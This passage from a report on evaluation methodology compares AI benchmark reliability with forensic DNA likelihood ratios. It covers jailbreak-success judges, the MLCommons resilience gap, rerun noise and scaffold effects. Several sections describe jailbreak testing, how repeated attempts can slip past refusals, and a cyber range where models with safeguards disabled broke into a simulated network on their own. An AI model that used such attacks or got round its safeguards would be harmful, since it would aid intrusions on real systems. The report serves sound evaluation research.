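This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for system B. People have to label a sample of responses from every system to find the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack, but researchers rarely do this.

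Ground truth is harder to obtain for safety evaluations than for a DNA laboratory's own test mixtures. Nobody knows in advance whether a model's response will be harmful, so people have to judge the response afterwards, and they sometimes disagree.

### Three judges compared

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests, and scored the results in three ways. The simplest method searched for refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a successful attack. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences. The third used a language model, Qwen3-30B, with written instructions to check whether each response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

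For one attack, the three judges' success rates were 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%. The attack ranked first of the eight by the first two judges' scores and last by the third's. The researchers read 50 of the final responses it drew from one model and found that 31 only restated the request, which contains no refusal but doesn't help anyone. The classifier was not always more lenient than Qwen3. For another attack, it found no successes, while Qwen3 found a success rate of 37.3%.

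The judges did agree on how the models ranked. Averaging each model's published scores over the eight attacks gives:

| Model | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2-7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

All three judges ranked the same model as the easiest to attack, but the measured success rate of attacks on Llama 2 ranged from 10% to 45% depending on the judge. These models were fairly far apart, though, and the ranking of more similar models might be less stable.

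Judge errors matter more when a test allows many attempts, because a single false positive makes the request count as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses.

Nguyen and colleagues saw something like this when they sent Llama 2 each unmodified request 100 times. With a single attempt, every judge had given a success rate of zero. With 100 attempts, the rates were 100%, 80% and 50%. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. An informal check by hand put the rate at about 42%, so repetition did expose unsafe behaviour, but the search for refusal phrases gave a rate more than twice as high. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers had not validated the Qwen3 judge or repeated the full experiment.

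### How MLCommons tries to make results comparable

The MLCommons benchmark sends each request to a model twice, once as written and once inside a jailbreak, with the same judge and settings. The difference between the two rates of safe responses is called the Resilience Gap. Across eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% without the jailbreak to 18.7% with it, a gap of 7.6 percentage points.

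Maple and colleagues checked the judge, a group of language models, against 859 responses labelled by people. It missed 16.4% of the violations and flagged 37.9% of the safe responses, the best balance among the judges they tried. They chose to keep missed violations low, which tends to increase false alarms.

The published error rates cannot be used to correct the benchmark's scores, because they do not apply to the main results. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe responses there, the observed rate would have been at least 37.9% even for perfectly safe models. The overall rate under attack was only 18.7%, so the judge must have made far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled responses. This may be because the labelled set contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

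Comparing two rates removes some of the error. Suppose the judge catches 84% of violations and flags 10% of safe responses (the second figure is invented), and a model's true unsafe rate rises from 5% to 20% under attack. The observed rate then rises from 13.7% to 24.8%. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the constant part of the false alarms, but the measured increase is about 11 points instead of the true 15.

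MLCommons also grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model. A ratio of 3 or more is "Poor", and one from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair". Division does not cancel the false alarms. With the same invented judge, a model with a true unsafe rate of 20% appears only 1.8 times as unsafe as a reference model with a true rate of 5%, although it is actually four times as unsafe. It would be graded "Fair" instead of "Poor".

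Both calculations assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may vary between models, attacks and conditions, in which case the errors don't fully cancel. Responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests, so the judge probably has different error rates on the two halves of each comparison.

This may help explain why three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. The models may have recognised the attacks and refused. They may also have failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have failed to understand the responses. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

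Comparing the benchmark's results across versions does not measure progress either. An earlier version reported a gap of 19.8 points, but MLCommons has since changed the models, requests, attacks and judge.

### When a weak test makes a model look safe

Tests of dangerous capabilities are meant to measure what a model can do, so their results depend heavily on elicitation. If a model refuses, lacks a necessary tool or runs out of time, the evaluator may record that it cannot do the task. Similarly, a high analytical threshold can hide a contributor to a DNA mixture.

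*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a cyber range designed to be hard even for the strongest models. The range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. It has stronger security than the institute's earlier range, "The Last Ones", and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

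Luck is an unlikely explanation. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this setup were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed on others. Three features of the test also affect what the result means.

The first is that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for a capability test because refusals would have hidden what the models can do. The result is therefore relevant to what someone could do after getting around the safeguards, but it doesn't measure how the public version would behave. OpenAI's refusal rate of 91.5% is more relevant to the public version, but it doesn't show whether repeating a refused request would work. If every request has an 8.5% chance of getting through on each attempt, at least one of ten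 attempts will succeed 59% of the time. But repeating a request achieves nothing if the same 8.5% of requests always get through and the rest never do.

The network also had no active defenders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. On a well-monitored network, staff might notice an intruder in that time and shut it out. The success rate against such a network is probably lower, but the test cannot show by how much.

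Finally, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, so the runs do not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra could have gained that access by itself. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that this was not enough to make the task easy. Only a rerun on a corrected network could show whether the Astra models need the extra access.

Another test also found that GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, but by a smaller margin. Irregular, which evaluates models' hacking abilities and worked with OpenAI on this test, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for Sol. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Repeated runs on one network can easily all succeed or all fail, while a large set of challenges of varying difficulty measures improvement more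 gradually.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have begun to test models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran a pilot in November 2024, led by the US, UK and Singapore. The network's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the third, which tested AI agents and focused on how the choice of method affects the results.

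One part of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and people from the participating institutes labelled the results. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. A low pass rate did not always mean harmful behaviour, because refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure, as did being unable to use the tools in some tasks. In English, the agent failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because it could not carry them out.

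Two other language models judged the same records. One disagreed with the human labels on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The MLCommons judge tended to be too strict, but these two were usually more lenient than people, except in Mandarin Chinese, where both were stricter. In one task, they classified a request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. In others, an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, while some judges counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

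People also disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such questions for each task before the test begins.

In the other part of the exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models on hacking tasks from two public benchmarks and varied the settings. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Raising the temperature made one model worse but hardly affected the other, possibly because the second model's sampling settings also excluded improbable tokens. Korea found no significant effect of temperature on safety in the fraud and leakage tests.

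Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved one model's success rate, even though it hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark. Neither model gained much beyond a million tokens. This finding may not carry over to stronger models, which could make better use of a long attempt.

Chance had a large effect on individual tasks. On the easier benchmark, each model attempted each of the 79 tasks ten times. One model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 39 tasks, and the other model did on 45. An evaluator who ran each task once could have missed many tasks that the models could solve. The fraud and leakage results came from a single run per model and language.

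In DNAmix 2021, dozens of laboratories analysed the same mixtures using their own procedures, but the institutes in this exercise agreed on a common setup and divided up the work. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests, and each institute in the hacking tests varied different settings. The results indicate which choices matter, but not how much the institutes would disagree if each evaluated the same model in its own way.

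## How much do scores vary when the harness stays the same, and how should that be reported?

An AI model's score can change even when the harness stays the same, because the model picks its words partly at random, computers differ in speed and memory, and the companies that host models make technical errors. A different set of equally suitable tasks would also have produced a different score. An evaluator can measure most of this variation and report it with the result.

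### Running the same agent again

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest measurement of rerun variation. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in the same scaffold.

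These gaps are between the extremes of ten runs, so two runs picked at random are usually closer together. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. A 2-point lead between two agents that have each run once is therefore no larger than the usual difference between two runs of a single agent.

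The scores varied about as much as before when the temperature was set to zero, which should in theory make every run identical. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

A single different token can change the rest of an attempt. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a Python web framework. Its first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. In the first run, it then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it wrote "Let me check", searched a whole directory and succeeded.

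Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, as when DeepSWE-preview's fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using the temperature to reduce noise. Lowering it can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which rerunning the same questions cannot average out. For example, suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong.

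The models in this experiment scored between 16% and 64%. A model that solves nearly every task has less room to vary. But Bjarnason and colleagues expect scores to vary more on longer tasks, because an early difference has more time to affect the result, though they did not test this.

### Computing resources and model hosts

The amount of computer memory available to an agent that writes and tests software can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how the company discovered this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The company's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its own computing system. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any attempt that exceeded the recommendation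 even for a moment, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed it to be exceeded briefly.

Anthropic then ran the same model and scaffold with six levels of resources, from the strict limit to no limit. Tripling the limit cut technical failures from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not significantly change the success rate, since most attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced failures by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The agent could now use methods that had previously run out of memory. In total, the unlimited setup scored 6 points higher than the strict one.

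A memory limit can also favour one model over another. On a statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of software packages and, under a strict limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the calculations from scratch, which needs much less memory.

The 6-point gap is between two extreme setups. Over the moderate range, scores differed by just under 2 points, and on SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that a lead of less than 3 points on an agent leaderboard deserves scepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That is a sensible rule of thumb for coding benchmarks, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one benchmark and one company's models.

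Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. It also introduced version numbers that show which old results are still usable. If the first number changes, evaluators have to rerun their models. If the second changes, they only have to regrade the saved attempts, and if the third changes, old scores remain valid.

Evaluators have less control over the companies that host models. In the experiment for Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, some hosts rejected requests because too many arrived at once, and others hit time limits. One host never received the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with established models. This is a problem for independent evaluators, who want to publish results soon after a release.

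The interface a harness uses to send requests can also affect scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface, and MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. Both companies develop models and have an interest in evaluators using their preferred interfaces. Epoch AI considers the service that hosts the model the largest source of variation in results, especially for models with downloadable weights. Its experiment somewhat exaggerates the host's effect because it counted technical errors as wrong answers.

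### The standard error of a score

If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that solves 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.020, or 2.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

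The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger collection of similar tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on exactly these tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger collection. Judging a model's programming ability usually requires generalized accuracy, but its estimate is more uncertain because it also depends on which tasks were in the benchmark.

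Reruns reduce only part of this uncertainty. With K runs of every task,

Var(score) = (V_task + V_rerun / K) / n

V_task measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and V_rerun measures how much results vary between attempts at the same task. Miller works through a case where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. V_task is then 1/12 and V_rerun is 1/6. For 500 tasks, the standard errors are:

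| Runs of each task | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 16 | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Unlimited | 1.3 points | 0 |

A common mistake is to treat 16 runs of 500 tasks as 8,000 independent tasks. In this example, that gives a standard error of 0.6 points instead of the correct 1.4 for generalized accuracy. The 16 attempts at a task share its difficulty, so they contain less information than attempts at 16 different tasks would.

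The same problem arises when tasks come in groups, such as several questions about one text. If every group has m tasks and their results have a correlation of r, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large, so the standard error almost doubles. Miller found that the correct standard error for Claude's results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was three times the simple one. For Claude's results on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. In the Singapore tests, the nine translations of each task also form a group, so there were 156 independent groups rather than 1,404 independent tasks.

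These calculations can show when chance is not a plausible explanation. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors. Both evaluators also used the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain it. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings, but cannot identify which ones because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. (The error bars on Epoch AI's charts show one standard error in each direction, which corresponds to about 68% confidence rather than 95%.)

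### Comparing two harnesses on the same tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 500 tasks under harness A and again under harness B:

| | Solved under B | Not solved under B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved under A | 310 | 40 |
| Not solved under A | 25 | 125 |

Harness A scores 70% and harness B scores 67%. If the evaluator treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 2.1²), or 2.9 points. This wastes information, because both harnesses ran the same easy and hard tasks. The 310 tasks that both solved and the 125 that neither solved don't contribute to the difference between the scores.

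A paired comparison looks at the difference task by task. If a tasks are solved only under A and b only under B,

difference = (a − b) / n

SE = √(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

The difference is 15 / 500, or 3.0 points, and the standard error is √(65 − 225/500) / 500, or 1.6 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points and barely includes zero, so the difference is not distinguishable from zero at that level. If one of the 25 tasks had gone to A instead of B, the interval would have excluded zero. Reporting that the harnesses perform equally well would be wrong, because a true difference of 5 points would also fit these data.

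If most of the 65 disagreements are due to chance, averaging four runs under each harness would cut the standard error from 1.6 to about 0.8 points, which would make a difference of 3 points clear. Reruns would help much less if the disagreements arise because each harness is consistently better at certain tasks.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that scores usually varied more between reruns than from lasting differences between the models on individual tasks. Pairing the models' results by task and averaging over reruns therefore work well together. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without either technique. With one technique, the required difference falls to 8 points, and with both it falls to between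 2 and 4.

The number of runs needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. With the median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, an evaluator needs 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. These figures are for performance on the same 500 tasks, and the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

### Comparing a scaffold swap with a rerun

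In the example, 65 of the 500 tasks (13%) had different outcomes under the two harnesses. That may not be strong evidence that the harness matters, because on the 45 hard tasks that Liu and Han used, reruns changed as many outcomes as scaffold swaps did. Their larger set gave a similar result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a swap changed 7% to 8% of outcomes and a rerun changed 6% to 8%.

One scaffold could still be better even if the percentages are equal, because the changes after a swap could all favour it, while the changes after a rerun should go in both directions about equally often. Liu and Han therefore looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably won. Two scaffolds had different results in both of two runs on 12 tasks. The same scaffold won both times on 5 of these and the winner changed on 7, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared two models instead, the same model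 won both times on 10 of 15 tasks. With so few tasks, they could have missed a modest scaffold effect.

Liu and Han also found that the files an agent edited varied almost as much after a rerun as after a scaffold swap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the sets of files edited in two attempts at a task was 0.80 after a rerun, 0.79 after a scaffold swap and 0.74 after a model swap.

A single run can mislead even on a large set of tasks. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. An evaluator who had done only the second run would probably have reported a scaffold effect.

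Reruns can also confirm that a difference is real. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much per attempt as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second.

Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun alongside every difference between scaffolds. Their calculations suggest that many small comparisons are not worth making. An evaluator would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time with 45 tasks, but would detect a 5-point difference four times out of five with 445 tasks.

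### Separating the sources of variation

A variance component is the part of the total variation that comes from one source. Researchers estimate these components by running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks, ideally more than once. They can then work out how much results change when only the model, the scaffold or the task changes.

| Source | Example | What averages it out |
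|---|---|---|
| Model | One model solves more tasks than another in every scaffold | Nothing (this is usually what the evaluator wants to measure) |
| Task | Some tasks are hard for every model | More tasks |
| Scaffold | One scaffold raises every model's score | More scaffolds |
| Task × model | One model is unusually good at database tasks | More tasks |
| Task × scaffold | A scaffold without a browser fails web tasks | More tasks |
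| Model × scaffold | One model often calls tools in a form that a scaffold rejects | More scaffolds |
| Rerun | The same agent solves a task once and then fails it | More runs or more tasks |

The rows with a multiplication sign are interactions. Without reruns, researchers cannot separate chance from the three-way interaction of task, model and scaffold.

Knowing the components helps an evaluator decide whether to add questions or rerun the existing ones. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. In the set about tables of data, results varied more between questions but were fairly consistent when a model answered the same question again. Results in the set about logical fallacies varied less between questions and more between repeated answers. Extra questions would therefore improve the precision of the table score more, while reruns would help the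 fallacy score more.

NIST suggests estimating such quantities with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer. NIST applied this method to 22 AI models and got narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy. The gain in precision depends on assumptions about how difficulties are distributed, so an evaluator has to check that those assumptions fit the data.

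More tasks cannot average away a scaffold effect, because the scaffold is the same on every task. Suppose the choice of scaffold typically shifts a model's score by 4 points, and the model solves half the tasks. With one scaffold and n tasks, the typical error in points, as a measure of the model itself, is

√(4² + 50² / n)

With 100 tasks this is 6.4 points. With 10,000 tasks it is 4.03, and adding more tasks can never bring it below 4. A huge benchmark would measure the combination of model and scaffold very precisely, but the scaffold would still throw off the estimate of the model by the same amount.

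Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this reasoning to rankings. They use a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the difference between models' observed scores would persist with other tasks and scaffolds. For n tasks and s scaffolds,

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_task×model / n + V_model×scaffold / s + V_rest / (n × s))

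V_rest combines rerun variation with the three-way interaction. The formula omits scaffold effects that raise every model's score equally, because they don't change the ranking.

In an invented example, the four components are 1, 1, 0.5 and 3.3, in the order of the formula. With 48 tasks in one scaffold, the reliability is 0.63. An unlimited number of tasks in that scaffold would raise it only to 0.67. Running 16 tasks in each of three scaffolds takes the same 48 attempts per model and gives 0.77.

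Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in real data from 29,923 attempts by 54 models, using 13 scaffolds, on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimate that adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

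They also estimated inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. It ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. At the low end, a model's rank in one scaffold poorly predicts its rank in another.

CORE-Bench has high inter-scaffold reliability even though Claude Opus 4.5's score on it differed by 36 points between scaffolds. Inter-scaffold reliability depends on how large such shifts are relative to the differences between models, ignoring any part of the shift that all models share, and CORE-Bench separated the models more clearly than any other benchmark in the analysis. A benchmark can therefore rank most models consistently across scaffolds and still give a poor idea of how well one of them performs.

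These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds and many combinations were missing. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from near zero to 0.58, and the one for CORE-Bench from 0.63 to 0.95. The intervals don't overlap, so the two benchmarks probably do differ, but the values could change considerably with more scaffolds.

Reliability also depends on what the evaluator wants to rank. For combinations of model and scaffold, it was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine benchmarks, because the scaffold's effect is then part of what the evaluator is measuring. For models alone, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. Such a leaderboard is therefore much more reliable for a company choosing a finished coding product than for a researcher who wants to know which model is best.

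For a general ranking of models, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the tasks over several benchmarks. They project that using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The leaderboard's full set of tests cost over $47,000, and a more balanced selection could reach similar reliability for about $19,000.

### Should the reported number have an interval?

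Forensic scientists disagree about whether a likelihood ratio (LR) should come with an interval. STRmix gives slightly different LRs when only its random numbers change, and its allele frequencies are estimated from limited population samples. Laboratories that use it often report the lower end of a range of LRs to allow for these uncertainties.

In *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty in the assessment of a likelihood ratio*, Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2016) argue against reporting an interval for a likelihood ratio (LR). They see the LR as a ratio of two probabilities that should already account for all of the expert's uncertainty, not as an estimate of some true value. They also argue that a court needs a single number to update its odds.

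Suppose an expert thinks the frequency of a suspect's genotype is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, with both equally likely. The LR would be 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Averaging the two frequencies gives 0.00505, so the LR is 1 / 0.00505, or about 198. This LR already accounts for the expert's uncertainty. Adding an interval from 100 to 10,000 could lead the court to count that uncertainty twice.

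Lund and Iyer (2017) disagree in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, pointing out that an expert's LR depends on the expert's choices, which a judge or juror might not share. If the expert in the example considered the lower frequency nine times as likely as the higher one, the LR would be about 917 instead of 198. They recommend showing how much the LR varies across reasonable models and assumptions.

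Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different kinds of uncertainty. An expert who knows how likely each possible value is can average over the values and report one number. There are no agreed weights for the choice between STRmix and TrueAllele, or between analytical thresholds, so reporting a separate result for each choice is more informative than a single number, which would obscure the disagreement.

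The argument against intervals is weaker for benchmark scores. A score estimates a definite quantity, such as the share of similar tasks a model would solve, and anyone can repeat the test to see how much the estimate varies. Lund and Iyer's argument applies to both fields. A standard error calculated within one harness doesn't include the variation between harnesses, so the evaluator should also report results from other reasonable harnesses.

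As the federal drug case showed, which end of an interval is cautious depends on the claim being made. For benchmark scores, the lower bound is cautious for a claim that a model is useful, and the upper bound for a claim that it lacks a dangerous capability. The simple standard error is misleading in the most important case. If a model fails all ten independent attempts at an attack, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

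### A model results table

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidance that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers.

NAAIMES, the international network that ran the joint tests, has also published advice for independent evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends calculating whether a benchmark has enough tasks to detect the difference of interest, and weighing extra tasks and runs against their cost. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for guidance on evaluating agents, where scaffolds and computing resources add the most variation.

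The table below uses invented data to show what an evaluator should report for the earlier example of 500 tasks and two harnesses. Rerunning harness A changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to harness B, so the 3-point difference should be interpreted with caution.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | This model solves more of these tasks with harness A than with harness B |
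| Model and access | Exact model version, developer's own interface, default temperature, high reasoning setting |
| Harnesses | Version numbers of A and B, with prompts, tools and grading code published |
| Limits | 8 hours per task, 4 GB of memory guaranteed and 12 GB allowed |
| Tasks | 500, each from a different software project, so no adjustment for groups |
| Runs | One with each harness, plus a rerun of A |
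| Technical failures | 3 attempts with A and 5 with B, all repeated successfully |
| Scores, with standard errors | A: 70.0% (2.0 points); B: 67.0% (2.1 points) |
| Tasks solved with only one harness | 40 with A, 25 with B |
| Paired difference | 3.0 points, standard error 1.6, 95% interval −0.1 to 6.1 |
| Rerun of A | 69.2%, with 62 changed outcomes (29 gained, 33 lost) |
| Average cost per attempt | A: $0.42; B: $0.39 |
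| Conclusion | A may be better, but more runs are needed; the result does not apply to other models or harnesses |

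## Can two different results both be right?

Two likelihood ratios (LRs) for the same sample can both be right if they compare different pairs of hypotheses. The training slides *False donors and Importance sampling* give an example with a clean sample from one person. When H2 was that an unrelated stranger left the DNA, the LR was 8.8 × 10¹⁸. When H2 was that someone in the US population left it, which includes the suspect's relatives, the LR fell by a factor of more than 8,000, to about 10¹⁵. It fell because the suspect's siblings, though few, are each far more likely than a stranger to share the suspect's genotype.

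Forensic scientists disagree about how many of the differences between laboratories they can excuse in this way.

### Is there a true likelihood ratio?

In 2018, the DNA commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics (ISFG) wrote that "there are no true likelihood ratios, just like there are no true models". In its view, each likelihood ratio (LR) depends on the hypotheses, data, assumptions and model behind it. Butler and colleagues quote the commission in their review for NIST and add that LRs have no reference standard. A laboratory can check a scale with a known weight, but in a test with known contributors it knows only whether the LR should be above or below 1.

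*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* reaches the same conclusion from the meaning of probability. A probability expresses what someone knows, so scientists with different knowledge can reasonably assign different probabilities. They can also reasonably assign different LRs, because an LR is a ratio of two probabilities. The article recommends rounding LRs to one significant figure, because only the order of magnitude matters.

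Itiel Dror, who studies bias in forensic work, objected in 2023 that "the same analysis must yield the same results", regardless of who does it or where. According to *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, the UK's Forensic Science Regulator has also demanded similar results whichever laboratory receives a case. This is partly about fairness, since a suspect's fate should not depend on where the police send the sample.

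Buckleton and colleagues replied to Dror in 2024 and did not deny the problem. In the trial they re-examined, likelihood ratios varied considerably because of case-by-case decisions, laboratory policies and, least of all, the program's random numbers. They propose regular international trials on moderately difficult mixtures, with quick feedback. They expect most laboratories to work out why their results differ from the majority's, and some to change their methods.

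Dror's rule is hard to apply, because people can disagree about what counts as the same analysis. Two laboratories with different analytical thresholds are arguably doing different analyses, so their disagreement wouldn't break the rule. But if the rule requires identical results from identical inputs, STRmix breaks it. When NIST, the FBI and ESR ran the program with the same files and settings, about 8% of the results varied by roughly a factor of ten. A more workable rule would require nearly the same LR from the same inputs, and a good reason for any difference in settings.

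But the ISFG's position can be used to excuse results that are wrong. Butler and colleagues describe a proficiency test in which participants gave LRs from 10² to 10²⁸ for the same four-person mixture. Seven others excluded a real contributor, and estimates of the number of contributors ranged from three to five. Nobody can say whether 10¹⁰ or 10²⁰ was the correct LR, but the exclusions were wrong, and so were the counts of three and five, because the sample was made with DNA from four people.

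Two defensible settings can also lead to opposite conclusions. *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* reports that when researchers raised the threshold from 100 to 150 rfu in STRmix, about nine in ten LRs changed by less than a factor of ten, but one fell from 15,000 to about 1/9,000,000. Both LRs follow from their settings, but a court would still need to know which settings to trust. Lund and Iyer, who also reject the idea of a unique LR, conclude that tests have to show that each way of calculating LRs is useful.

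### Checking LRs without a true value

One such test measures discrimination, which is how well a program separates contributors from non-contributors. Researchers run the program on many known contributors and non-contributors, then count how many in each group have LRs above each of several cut-offs. In one comparison, *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* found that EuroForMix supported more of the true contributors than LRmix, which ignores peak heights. The two programs falsely supported non-contributors at similar rates.

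Discrimination depends only on the order of the LRs. If a faulty program squared every LR, it would still rank everyone in the same order but would greatly overstate the evidence.

Calibration tests whether the LRs are the right size. An LR of x should occur x times as often among contributors as among non-contributors:

P(LR = x | H1) / P(LR = x | H2) = x

Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 contributors and 10,000 non-contributors. If 500 contributors get an LR of about 100, about 5 non-contributors should too. If 50 do, the LR that the program reports as 100 should be only 10. Researchers can often correct such errors. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022), for example, used samples with known answers to convert raw scores into better-calibrated LRs.

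The condition also limits how often the evidence can mislead. Adding up the probabilities of all values y that are at least x gives

P(LR ≥ x | H2) = Σ P(LR = y | H1) / y ≤ 1/x

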